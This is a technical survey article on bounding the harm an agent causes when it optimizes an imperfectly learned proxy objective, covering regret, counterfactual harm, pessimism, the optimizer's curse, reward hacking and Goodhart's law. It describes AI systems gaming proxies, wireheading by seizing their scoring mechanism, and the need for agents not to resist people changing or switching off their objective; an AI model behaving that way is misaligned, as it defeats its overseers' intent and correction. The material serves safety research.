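# Bounding harm from acting on an imperfectly learned objective

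## The problem, the terms and a worked case

An agent acts on a learned objective when it ranks its options by a score that someone fitted to data or wrote by hand to stand in for a value that nobody can write down. Typically, people rate or compare examples of the kind that normally occur, a training procedure fits a model to their judgements, and the agent searches for plans that the model scores highly. A thorough search reaches plans unlike any of the examples, and the model may be very wrong about a few of them. Research on bounding the harm studies what guarantees about the outcome are still possible and what assumptions about the model's errors they require.

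Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars regulate the flow among human drivers. The aim is short commutes, but a designer might reasonably reward average speed instead, since the two go together in normal human driving. When the cars optimized this proxy alone, the correlation no longer held, and commutes were worse than with cars that drove like people. Jessica Taylor, whose abstract appears in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), imagined an agent whose task is to win money on the stock market and whose utility function leaves out market crashes. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed systems that draw many candidate answers from a language model and return the one that an imperfect reward model scores highest.

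All of these use the same four objects. The true objective V is the actual value of outcomes to the people the agent acts for, which the agent never fully observes. The proxy U is the score the agent optimizes instead of V. The base distribution μ is a trusted distribution over plans, such as the plans people usually follow, on which someone has checked the proxy. The agent's own distribution over plans is π. For a pure maximizer, π puts all its probability on the plan with the highest U.

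An overestimate is the amount by which U exceeds V for a given plan. Overestimates are the dangerous kind of error for a maximizer, because underestimating a good plan only makes the agent miss it, while overestimating a terrible plan makes the search favor it. Misspecification is a gap between model and truth that no amount of further data of the same kind would close.

### A case with 1,000 plans

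Suppose there are 1,000 plans and μ makes them equally likely. On plans i = 1 to 999 the proxy is perfect, with U = V = i/1000. On the last plan, U = 2 and V = −100.

A maximizer picks the last plan and gets −100. A random draw from μ gets (499.5 − 100)/1,000 = 0.3995 on average, where 499.5 is the sum of the ordinary values. The overestimate is 102 on the last plan and zero elsewhere, so its average under μ is 0.102. An inspector who checks 100 different plans at random has a 90% chance of finding no error.

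The base distribution μ can also cause harm here. Its average would be exactly 0.5 without the last plan, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster lowers the average for ordinary behaviour by about a tenth of a point. People who act by μ accept that risk, but the maximizer chooses the disastrous plan every time.

### Behaviour that unfolds over time

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards, a plan is a whole course of behaviour. The agent is in some state s and takes an action a, and the environment moves it to a new state with a probability that depends on both. A policy is a rule that fixes, for every state, the probability of each action. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. With r for the reward at each step, the expected return of a policy is

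J = (1 − γ) × E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where the factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to one.

The occupancy measure of a policy, d(s, a), is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s taking action a:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

If γ = 0.9 and a robot spends its first step in the hall and every later step in the kitchen, its occupancy is 0.1 for the hall and 0.9 for the kitchen. With a reward of 1 for each step in the hall and 3 for each step in the kitchen, the return is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8.

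That calculation works in general. Collecting the terms of J by state and action, instead of by time, gives J = Σ d(s, a) r(s, a), a standard result that Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) prove in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*. Expected return is therefore linear in the occupancy measure, with the rewards as fixed coefficients, so a policy whose occupancy is the average of two others' earns the average of their returns. Return is not linear in the action probabilities, because changing behaviour in one state alters how often the agent reaches the others. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) treats this as a case of hidden convexity, in which a problem is non-convex in one set of variables but convex in another.

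Not every d is possible, because the share of time in each state has to equal the share that comes from starting there plus the discounted flow in from other states. The d that meet these conditions form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the convex hull of the points for deterministic policies. A linear function on such a solid always reaches its maximum at a corner, so some deterministic policy always maximizes the proxy, however narrow its lead over the alternatives.

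What makes all this useful for bounding harm is that d depends on the policy and the environment but not on the reward. If U and V are two reward functions, the same d serves for both, and

J_U − J_V = Σ d(s, a) × (U(s, a) − V(s, a)).

The error in an agent's expected score is the pointwise error averaged over the situations the agent encounters. In a one-shot choice among plans, the average is weighted by π instead of d. For the 1,000 plans, the error is 0.102 under μ and 102 under the maximizer. The proxy is the same in both cases, but the maximizer puts a weight of 1 on a plan that has a weight of 1/1,000 under μ.

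### Regret, loss against a baseline, and counterfactual harm

Regret is the true value of the best available plan minus the true value of the plan chosen. The best plan in the worked case is worth 0.999, so the maximizer's regret is 100.999 and the expected regret of a random draw is 0.5995. Regret includes losses from missed opportunities as well as from disasters.

Loss against a baseline measures how much worse the outcome is than what trusted behaviour, or doing nothing, would have given. The maximizer loses 100.3995 against the average of μ, while an agent that draws from μ loses nothing. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) defines a safe policy as one whose true performance is no worse than that of the baseline, such as the strategy a company or hospital follows now.

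Regret exceeds loss by a constant, the distance between the best plan and the baseline, which is 0.5995 in the worked case. Any ceiling on regret is therefore also a ceiling on loss, but it may be too high to be useful. Petrik and colleagues prove a regret bound for a policy that treats a learned simulator as accurate, but warn that the policy may still be unsafe to deploy. An agent that copies the baseline forever has zero loss but never closes the distance to the best plan. Huang and colleagues measure regret against a chosen comparator policy that need not be the best possible. If the comparator is the base policy, their regret is the same as loss against the baseline.

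Counterfactual harm is a finer measure. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% alive, yet only the second kills people who would have recovered untreated: a fifth of the half who would have lived, or 10% of all patients. The definition captures the difference by comparing each outcome with what would have happened to the same person under a default action. With V for the person's utility, the harm is the expected value of

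max(0, V under the default − V under the action),

and the benefit is the same expression with the two terms swapped. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the expected gain over the default. For the lethal treatment that is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

The worked case splits the same way. Suppose the default is an independent draw from μ and the agent picks plan 600, worth 0.6. This beats the baseline by 0.2005 on average. But the person might have drawn one of the 399 better plans, which contributes an expected shortfall of 0.0798. The expected benefit is 0.2803, of which 0.1006 comes from avoiding the last plan. So an agent can have no loss against the baseline and still do counterfactual harm.

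The main theorem of Richens and colleagues covers objectives that depend only on the context, the action and the outcome, as ordinary reward functions in machine learning do. It requires a mild condition, that among the default action and two others, no action's worst outcome is at least as good as another's best outcome. Then, for any such objective, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes under which maximizing the objective leads to a needlessly harmful action, meaning that another action has at least as much expected utility and strictly less expected harm. Retraining in the changed environment does not help, because the objective contains no information about what would have happened under a different action.

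*Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) objects that minimizing harm in this sense can lead in a circle. In its invented tuberculosis example, strong antibiotics are at least as likely to help a patient as to harm them compared with no treatment, and the same is true of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. Yet between two thirds and five sixths of patients would do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment. The circle depends on counting how many people end up worse off while ignoring by how much. The definition above avoids it by weighing each loss by its size and, with one fixed default, giving every action a single number. The other part of the objection still holds, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so even a perfect randomized trial gives only a range for the probability of harm.

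Loss in expected value avoids this difficulty because it requires only the average outcome under each course of action. From here on, unqualified "harm" means loss against the baseline.

The baseline must still be chosen, and a poor choice makes the guarantee meaningless. Doing nothing is a natural candidate that can be a poor choice. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that an agent driving a car on a highway probably crashes if it does nothing. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, note that under the definition of Richens and colleagues the default action can never count as harmful, even when a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a terrible allergic reaction. Measuring loss against a baseline has the same problem, because an agent that copies a bad baseline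 exactly has zero loss.

In a guarantee on expected loss, "worst" refers to the worst V that its assumption allows, so individual draws can still turn out badly. Drawing from μ has zero expected loss but still gives −100 once in a thousand draws.

### What "nearly right" can mean

Every guarantee depends on an assumption about how far U is from V. The worked case satisfies some of the common assumptions but not others, so they are not interchangeable.

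| Assumption | Exact form | In the 1,000-plan case |
|---|---|---|
| Small error everywhere | The gap between U and V is at most ε on every plan | Largest gap 102 |
| Small average error under μ | The mean gap, or mean squared gap, under μ is at most ε | Mean 0.102, mean square 10.4 |
| Correlation under μ | U and V have correlation r > 0 over draws from μ | r ≈ −0.07 |
| Small angle | U and V, as vectors, point in nearly the same direction | About 94 degrees |
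| Membership in a set | V belongs to a known set of candidates | Depends on the set |

Laidlaw and colleagues reject the first assumption as unrealistic because they found that practical proxies can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. An assumption about average error is easier to defend, because training on examples from μ directly reduces that error. Huang and colleagues use average squared error, which is far more sensitive to a single huge mistake, as the jump from 0.102 to 10.4 shows.

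Laidlaw and colleagues themselves propose the correlation condition. It allows unlimited error on plans that μ rarely or never produces. The worked case narrowly fails it because one plan in a thousand is bad enough to make the correlation slightly negative, even though the correlation is perfect on the other 999. If the last plan were worth −50 instead of −100, r would be about 0.016 and U would qualify, but a maximizer would still end up with −50.

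Karwowski and colleagues measure the angle between U and V after projecting out the components of reward that don't affect how policies compare. The angle is zero exactly when U and V rank all policies the same way. For equally likely one-shot plans, the projection subtracts the average from each, so the cosine of the angle is the correlation between U and V.

An ambiguity set is the set of objectives that the decision-maker treats as possible and guards against. Membership in the set does not by itself imply that an objective is close to the learned one. In the worked case, V belongs to an ambiguity set that lets any single plan be worth as little as −100, but not to one limited to objectives within 0.1 of U on every plan. Petrik and colleagues apply the same idea to a model of the environment, assuming that the true transition probabilities lie within a stated distance of the estimated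 ones in each state.

One can also ignore the values U and V assign and look only at the order they give. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use the rate at which U and V disagree about which of two random draws from μ is better, because people usually train reward models on such comparisons. By that standard the proxy in the worked case is excellent, since it puts 99.8% of pairs in the right order. But the figure would be the same if the last plan were worth minus a million, and Sriraman and Block accept that a small disagreement rate does not bound regret in true value.

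## When the learned objective is nearly right everywhere

A limit on the error of every single plan is the strongest assumption in the table above, and it gives a guarantee that takes three lines to prove. Suppose U and V never differ by more than ε. Let b be the plan with the highest true value and m the plan with the highest proxy score, which is the one a maximizer picks. Then

V(b) ≤ U(b) + ε, because the error on b is at most ε;

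U(b) ≤ U(m), because m has the highest score;

U(m) ≤ V(m) + ε, because the error on m is at most ε.

Together these give V(b) − V(m) ≤ 2ε. The maximizer's regret is at most twice the largest error, no matter how many plans there are or how thoroughly the agent searches them.

An example with two plans shows that the factor of 2 cannot be reduced. Let ε = 0.1. Plan A is worth 0.6 and plan B is worth 0.4, but the proxy scores both at 0.5. An agent that breaks the tie in favor of B has a regret of 0.2, which equals 2ε. Raising B's score and true value by the same small amount removes the tie and leaves the regret just under 0.2.

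For behaviour that unfolds over time, the error in expected return is the occupancy-weighted average of the reward errors, so it is at most ε and the regret is again at most 2ε. Many papers leave out the factor 1 − γ and use the plain discounted sum of rewards, which makes the bound 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is then 2 instead of 0.02. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discounted sum can reach 100, so both bounds equal 2% of the range of possible returns.

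The bound covers only errors in the reward. Errors in the agent's model of the environment can cause far greater losses because they compound. Suppose a model predicts a reward of 1 at every step, for a total of 100 at γ = 0.99, but each step actually carries a 1% chance that the rewards stop for good. The true total is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. The simulation lemma is the standard way to bound the error in value caused by errors in a model. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) shows that the lemma's original bound becomes vacuous at the large discount factors common in reinforcement learning, and proves the tightest possible bound.

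### Why overestimates matter more than underestimates

For the 1,000 plans, the largest error is 102, so the 2ε bound allows a regret of up to 204. This is uninformative because regret can't exceed the gap between the best and worst plans, which is only 100.999.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a finer bound that treats errors in the two directions differently. It holds for any U and V:

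V(b) − V(m) ≤ minₓ ( [V(b) − V(x)] + [V(x) − U(x)] ) + maxₓ ( U(x) − V(x) ).

To prove it, take any plan x and write the regret as

[V(b) − U(x)] + [U(x) − U(m)] + [U(m) − V(m)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because m has the highest score. The last bracket is the overestimate of m, which cannot exceed the largest overestimate of any plan. Since x was arbitrary, we can choose the x that makes V(b) − U(x) smallest. Writing that difference as [V(b) − V(x)] + [V(x) − U(x)] gives the theorem.

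The minimum is small as long as there is one nearly optimal plan that the proxy doesn't badly underestimate, but the maximum is small only if the proxy doesn't badly overestimate any plan. When every error is at most ε, setting x = b recovers the 2ε bound.

Suppose the proxy in the worked case gave the correct value for plan 990 and the last plan, and −1,000 for the other 998. It would be wrong by about a thousand almost everywhere, yet the maximizer would pick plan 990 and have a regret of 0.009. The original proxy is wrong about one plan and causes a regret of 100.999. The bound of Buckman and colleagues is exact in both versions, as it is whenever the agent picks the plan that the proxy overestimates most. For the original proxy, the bound's minimum term is 0.999 − 2 = −1.001 and its maximum term is 102, which add up to 100.999.

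The largest overestimate does not depend on how often the overestimated plan occurs in ordinary behavior. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with five possible outputs and two proxies, each with a largest overestimate of 0.9. One proxy favors two rare, poor outputs, with base probabilities of 0.035 and 0.005. Mild selection by score raises the average true reward from 0.3085 to about 0.680, but stronger selection then lowers it toward 0.100. The other proxy has its largest overestimate on the most common output, which has a base probability of 0.5, and selection lowers the true reward from the start. An early improvement is therefore weak evidence that a proxy will remain reliable under stronger optimization.

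### Three conditions for a policy

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. An online post, *Bounding Goodhart's Law*, asks how bad the effect can be when the reward function is only slightly wrong. It compares the agent's policy with a reference policy and shows that the agent does at most 3ε worse, in true return, under these conditions:

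- The proxy underestimates the reference policy by at most ε.
- The agent's policy scores at most ε less than the reference policy on the proxy.
- The proxy overestimates the agent's policy by at most ε.

Adding the three inequalities gives the result. An agent that exactly maximizes the proxy never scores below the reference policy on the proxy, so its limit is 2ε.

The reference policy need not be the best one. If it is the way a person behaves, the result limits how much worse the agent can do than that person, and people can check for underestimates by labelling examples of their own behaviour. Checking for overestimates is harder, because the proxy must not overestimate the policy the agent ends up with, and optimization favours policies with high scores whether or not the scores are accurate. Buckman and colleagues avoid having to predict which policy the search will find by considering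 the worst overestimate of any policy.

The post illustrates the asymmetry with a state that can be any real number. The true reward is 1 at exactly s = 1 and 0 everywhere else. Proxy A gives 1 at s = 0.999 and 0 elsewhere. Proxy B gives 0.999 at s = 1, 0.001 at s = 0.999, −10 at s = 2 and 0 elsewhere. Applying both bounds to a one-shot choice of state gives:

| | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
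| Largest error in either direction | 1 | 10 |
| Largest overestimate | 1 | 0.001 |
| Regret allowed by the 2ε bound | 2 | 20 |
| Regret allowed by Buckman and colleagues' bound | 1 | 0.002 |
| Actual regret of a maximizer | 1 | 0 |

Proxy A puts the reward in almost the right place, but an agent that maximizes it goes to 0.999, where the true reward is zero. Proxy B is very wrong about s = 2, but this error only keeps the agent away from a state it had no reason to visit.

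### The optimizer's curse

A proxy can be unsafe even if its errors are unbiased, meaning that they average out to zero on each plan, because choosing the plan with the highest score favors overestimates. Suppose two plans have equal true value, and each score is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The higher score is too low only if both are, which happens a quarter of the time. So the chosen plan's score is too high three quarters of the time, and the average overestimate is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

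Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1 and plans of equal value, they found an average overestimate of 0.85 for the best-looking of three plans and 1.54 for the best-looking of ten. The overestimate is smaller when errors rise and fall together. If the two scores in the example were always wrong in the same direction, the average overestimate would be zero.

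The proof takes one line. This is a slight variant of the version that Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives:

U(m) − V(m) ≥ U(b) − V(m) ≥ U(b) − V(b).

The right-hand side averages zero because the score of b is unbiased, so the overestimate of the chosen plan averages zero or more. The average of the middle expression is the expected regret, which therefore can't exceed the average overestimate of the chosen plan.

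It can be much smaller. When all the plans are equally good, the agent is in for a disappointment but has no regret, since no other choice would have been better. If the true values of three plans are −1, 0 and 1, the average overestimate is 0.54 and the agent misses the best plan 27% of the time, which puts the expected regret somewhere between 0.27 and 0.54. (The original article had 0.22 for this overestimate, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after finding an error in their simulation.)

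The curse is worse when some options have much less data than others, because the estimates for those options are noisier. Buckman and colleagues describe 1,000 actions that each give a reward of 0 or 1. The first gives 1 with probability 0.99, and each of the others does so with probability 0.01. The data contain 10,000 trials of the first action and one trial of each of the others. Almost certainly, at least one of the bad actions got a reward of 1 on its only trial, so its average is perfect, while the good action failed at least once. An agent that picks the action with the highest average will nearly always choose a bad one, giving up 0.98 in expected reward compared with the good one.

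To correct for the optimizer's curse, Smith and Winkler treat each score as a noisy measurement, combine it with a prior estimate of the plan's value, and choose the plan with the highest combined estimate. This removes the curse if the probabilities are right, but Ben-Haim questions where those probabilities would come from.

More data reduces random error but does not correct misspecification. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, consider a treatment whose dose ranges from 0 to 1. In one version of their example, the benefit rises in a straight line to 1 at a dose of 0.99, then drops to 0 at a dose of 1. Fitting a straight line through the origin to unlimited data gives a mean squared error of only about 0.003. The line predicts the greatest benefit, 0.995, at a dose of 1, where the actual benefit is 0. Checking the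 choice with a second model fitted to fresh data would catch a sampling error, but here the second model would be the same line and repeat the wrong prediction.

Bastani and colleagues also simulated placing refugees in cities, and built the simulation so that no placement rule could beat random assignment. A standard method, which evaluates a rule using a fitted model's own predictions, still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%.

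### The pessimism principle

If overestimates do the damage, one can lower every score until none are left. Suppose someone can supply a width w(x) for each plan such that U(x) and V(x) differ by at most w(x). The agent then maximizes L(x) = U(x) − w(x) instead of U(x). Since L never exceeds V, the term for the largest overestimate drops out of Buckman and colleagues' bound. Setting x = b in what remains gives

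regret ≤ V(b) − L(b) = V(b) − U(b) + w(b) ≤ 2w(b).

This is the 2ε bound with the largest error on any plan replaced by the uncertainty about the best plan. The proxy can be very wrong about every other plan, as long as the widths are large enough to cover the errors. Buckman and colleagues call this approach the pessimism principle, which means choosing the plan that would be best in the worst world that is still plausible.

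Choosing the plan with the highest L limits harm as well as regret. If m now denotes that plan and c is any trusted plan, then V(m) ≥ L(m) ≥ L(c) ≥ V(c) − 2w(c). The agent therefore loses at most 2w(c) relative to c, which is small if people have tried c many times.

In the example with 1,000 actions, a standard statistical inequality gives widths that hold for all actions at once with 95% probability. The width is about 0.023 for the action with 10,000 trials and 2.3 for each of the others. The good action still scores about 0.97, and a bad action with a perfect record falls to −1.3.

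Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove the corresponding result for agents that learn a policy from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. Their regret is at most twice the sum of the widths along the best policy's trajectory. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the discounted form, in which a width t steps after the start is weighted by γᵗ.

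Pessimism can do worse than optimism. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, studied choices among a finite number of options, each tried a fixed number of times. They proved that pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules have the same worst-case regret, up to logarithmic factors. If the data cover only bad options, a pessimistic rule picks one of those, while an optimistic rule tries something new and does better. They argue for pessimism on the grounds that situations where it does better are more common, since it needs data on just one good option, while optimism needs data on all the options worse than some good one.

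The rules tie on regret but not on loss against a well-tested option, where only the pessimistic rule guarantees a bound of 2w(c).

In experiments on four simplified Atari games, Buckman and colleagues found that pessimism sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. When the data came from a nearly optimal player, the pessimistic agent did about as well as the player, while the agent that used its estimates without adjustment did poorly. But in the game Freeway, with more varied data, the pessimistic agent barely improved on imitation, and the unadjusted agent came close to the best possible play.

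### Uncertainty where there are no data

How well pessimism works depends on the widths. In the case of the 1,000 plans, if w is 0.01 on the ordinary plans and 102 on the last one, the pessimist picks plan 999 and has no regret. If w is 0.01 on the last plan too, that plan's adjusted score is 1.99 and the pessimist picks it, just as a maximizer would. Subtracting 102 from every score doesn't help either, because the ranking stays the same. Buckman and colleagues point out that pessimism helps only if it varies from plan to plan.

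Jin and colleagues' theorem requires that, with high probability, the widths cover the error for every combination of state and action at once, including combinations that never occur in the data. This is easy to satisfy when the list of options is finite and the range of rewards is known, because an option without data can be given a width equal to the whole range. An agent with these widths will avoid untried options unless all the familiar ones are very bad.

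Narrower widths require an assumption that connects unfamiliar cases to familiar ones. Jin and colleagues assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known list of features. Data about some states then provide information about others with similar features, and the widths depend on how well the data cover each combination of features. If the linear assumption is false, the widths can be too small for the cases the data don't cover. For neural networks, Buckman and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no one knew how to compute a valid width narrower than the whole range. Later methods penalize the scores of reward models by estimates of their uncertainty, but the theorem applies only if those estimates are at least as large as the actual errors.

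These theorems also assume that the recorded rewards are samples of the true reward, which may not hold when the score stands in for human values. If people consistently approve of something that is bad for them, more labels narrow the widths around the wrong value.

A commenter on *Bounding Goodhart's Law* objects to the whole approach because the post assumes a correct model of the environment and no adversarial pressure. In the commenter's view, the post covers only "regressional Goodhart", in which selecting for a noisy score also selects for the noise, as in the optimizer's curse.

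The other objection, from Abram Demski, is that a uniform bound on the error is unrealistic, because the proxy can be completely wrong about some plans. An agent that wireheads, meaning that it seizes control of its own scoring mechanism, can get the highest possible score whatever happens to the people it was meant to serve, and then ε is as large as the whole range of values. Demski thinks it more realistic to assume a low average error over some distribution, such as the plans that people might think up. This assumption gives no good bound for a maximizer, since regret can be large even when the average error is low, as *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* also shows. Demski expects it to be more useful for quantilizers, which pick at random from the better-scoring part of such a distribution.

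## Why being right in most cases does not protect a maximizer

An average error can stay low while the worst error grows without limit. Suppose the worked case has N plans instead of 1,000. The ordinary plans are worth i/N, and the proxy is right about all of them. The proxy still gives the last plan a score of 2, but the plan's true value is 2 − 0.102N. The proxy therefore overestimates this plan by 0.102N. The plan's probability under μ is 1/N, so the average error is 0.102 for any N.

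| Number of plans | Average error under μ | Average value of a random draw | Value of the maximizer's choice | Chance that 100 checks find the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.102 | 0.3995 | −100 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.102 | 0.398 | −10,198 | 0.1% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.102 | 0.398 | −1,019,998 | 0.001% |

People who draw plans from μ hardly notice the difference, because the last plan becomes rarer as fast as it becomes worse. The maximizer picks that plan every time, so its rarity under μ does not limit the harm.

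In general, an average error of ε allows an overestimate of ε/p on a plan that has probability p under μ. A limit of ε on the mean squared error is stricter and allows only √(ε/p), but this also grows without bound as p shrinks. If the mean squared error stays at 10.4, as in the original case, an overestimate of 10,200 is still possible with ten million plans.

A positive correlation between the proxy and true value under μ doesn't protect a maximizer either, as the variant with a last plan worth −50 showed. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with only three possible outputs, in which the proxy correlates positively with true value but gives its highest score to the worst output, which has a base probability of 2%.

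### Proxies that can never mislead

One might hope to design a proxy for which this can't happen, perhaps by leaving out details that don't matter much. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied when such proxies exist. They call two reward functions U and V hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if some pair of policies π and π′ has

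J_U(π) < J_U(π′) and J_V(π) > J_V(π′).

A proxy U and a true objective V are unhackable if no move from one policy π to another policy π′ raises the return under U while lowering it under V. A constant reward meets this condition because it ranks all policies equally, but it is useless for choosing between them. A proxy that ranks all policies exactly as V does is also unhackable, but finding one is as hard as finding V.

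Their intermediate example is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, so V is the number of clean rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse set of clean rooms above a better one, although it sometimes ranks them equal.

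This stops being true once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and also the attic half the time. The first policy scores higher on the proxy (1 versus 0.5), but its true value is lower (1 versus 1.5).

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions, as long as the agent can reach every state and has at least two actions. If the agent can use any policy, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if one is constant or both rank all policies the same way.

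Return is linear in the occupancy measure, so around any policy's occupancy measure, the directions that raise the proxy return J_U fill one half of the space and the directions that lower the true return J_V fill another. These halves overlap unless U and V point in exactly the same direction, after removing the components that don't affect how policies compare. If the policy gives every action some probability, small changes in every direction are possible, including changes into the overlap, which raise the proxy return and lower the true return. Even a one-degree angle between U and V therefore makes them hackable.

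Restricting the agent to policies that are nearly optimal according to the proxy, or to policies that are nearly deterministic, doesn't help. The argument applies to any set that contains some policy and all sufficiently small variations on it, and both of these sets do.

Finite sets of policies are an exception. For any true reward and any finite set containing at least two policies with different occupancies, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. We can find one by rotating V gradually until it reverses the order of two policies. Just before the first reversal, those policies must tie, and the reward function at that point is unhackable. The set of all deterministic policies is finite, which is why the robot's two-room proxy worked at first.

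Even then, there is little freedom. Skalse and colleagues examined a world with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. In their example ranking, only two of the six pairs of policies can tie without making all four policies equal. Some infinite sets of policies are also exceptions, but only if they contain no policy together with all its small variations.

The theorem rules out a guarantee of no harm but not a guarantee of limited harm, because it ignores how much true value is at stake. A proxy that is within 0.001 of the true value on every plan is usually hackable, but a maximizer's regret is at most 0.002. The definition of hackability also counts policies that are excellent but score badly on the proxy, and a search for high scores is unlikely to find those. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate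 change in the process.

### Leaving out something that matters

The size of the loss is the subject of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a state of the world is a list of attributes, and V increases with each of them. The proxy also increases with each attribute it includes, but it leaves out at least one. They prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under four conditions:

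- Resources are limited, and raising any attribute uses some of them up.
- Extreme trade-offs are bad. For any level of value u, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall very low.
- The agent keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can get.

The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among all possible states worth at least u. From there, the agent can lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise an included one. The proxy score is then higher than in any state worth at least u, so the state the agent is heading for must be worth less than u. This holds for every u, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

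For example, let x and y be two attributes with x + y ≤ 0, let V = −e^(−x) − e^(−y), and let the proxy be x alone. Starting from x = −1 and y = 1, V is about −3.1. As the agent trades y for x, the proxy rises steadily, but V rises only until it reaches −2 at x = y = 0, then falls. If y can drop to −5, V ends at about −148, and if y can drop to −10, V ends at about −22,000.

The second condition is essential because if V were x + y, every trade would be neutral and the agent could continue forever without doing harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the condition holds when each attribute contributes separately to value and to resource use, the resources needed for each additional unit of it never fall below some positive level, and the value it adds per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as it grows. They illustrate this with a recommender system whose designers care about ad revenue,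 engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being but can reward only two of these. Whichever two the designers choose, the system eventually leaves users worse off than at the start.

Checking the proxy on ordinary cases might not reveal that it omits y. If y hardly varies in those cases, the proxy will still rank nearly all of them correctly.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two solutions. One is to require the agent to keep every omitted attribute at its starting level. If the proxy is the true value function V with those attributes held constant, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value. This is difficult because the agent has to avoid affecting things that nobody listed.

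The other solution is to let people replace the proxy at regular intervals. This is not enough by itself, because the agent might destroy a great deal of y for a tiny gain in x before anyone can react. In the worst case, people can do no better than switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it reduces omitted attributes only as much as it must to raise included ones. Then, if the proxy contains the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources, small improvements in the proxy also improve V.

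In the example, x adds about 2.7 per unit at the start and y adds about 0.37, so rewarding x is right at first. When x and y both reach zero, they add the same amount per unit, and someone has to stop the agent. The guarantee requires people to know these rates, the agent to change the world slowly compared with how fast they react, and the agent not to interfere when they change its objective.

Combining the two remedies gives a stronger result. If the agent leaves omitted attributes unchanged and people keep updating the proxy to include the attributes that are most and least valuable per unit of resources, the world converges to the best possible state.

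### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that can break the link between a proxy and a goal.

Regressional Goodhart is the selection for noise that causes the optimizer's curse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. It describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest variant to overcome, since Bayesian reasoning corrects for it.

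The damage from the noise depends on its distribution. If the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, a plan that scores 6 is worth 3 on average. The score overstates the plan's value, but plans with higher scores are still better on average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this can fail when extreme errors are more common. If the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, higher scores go with lower true values among the top-scoring options.

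In extremal Goodhart, the search reaches states where the proxy and the goal are related differently than in ordinary states. This can happen because the model is too simple, like a straight line fitted to a curve that bends outside the observed range, or because the relationship itself changes, as when the wind exceeds a gauge's design limits and the gauge starts to read too low. The 1,000-plan case is an example, as is the traffic simulator in which high average speed no longer corresponded to short commutes.

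Causal Goodhart happens when acting on a system breaks a relationship that held while people only observed it. Wind measurements can show where to build windmills, but building many in one area changes the wind. A teacher who alters test scores raises them without anyone learning more.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with different goals. The standard example, which may not be true, is that British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

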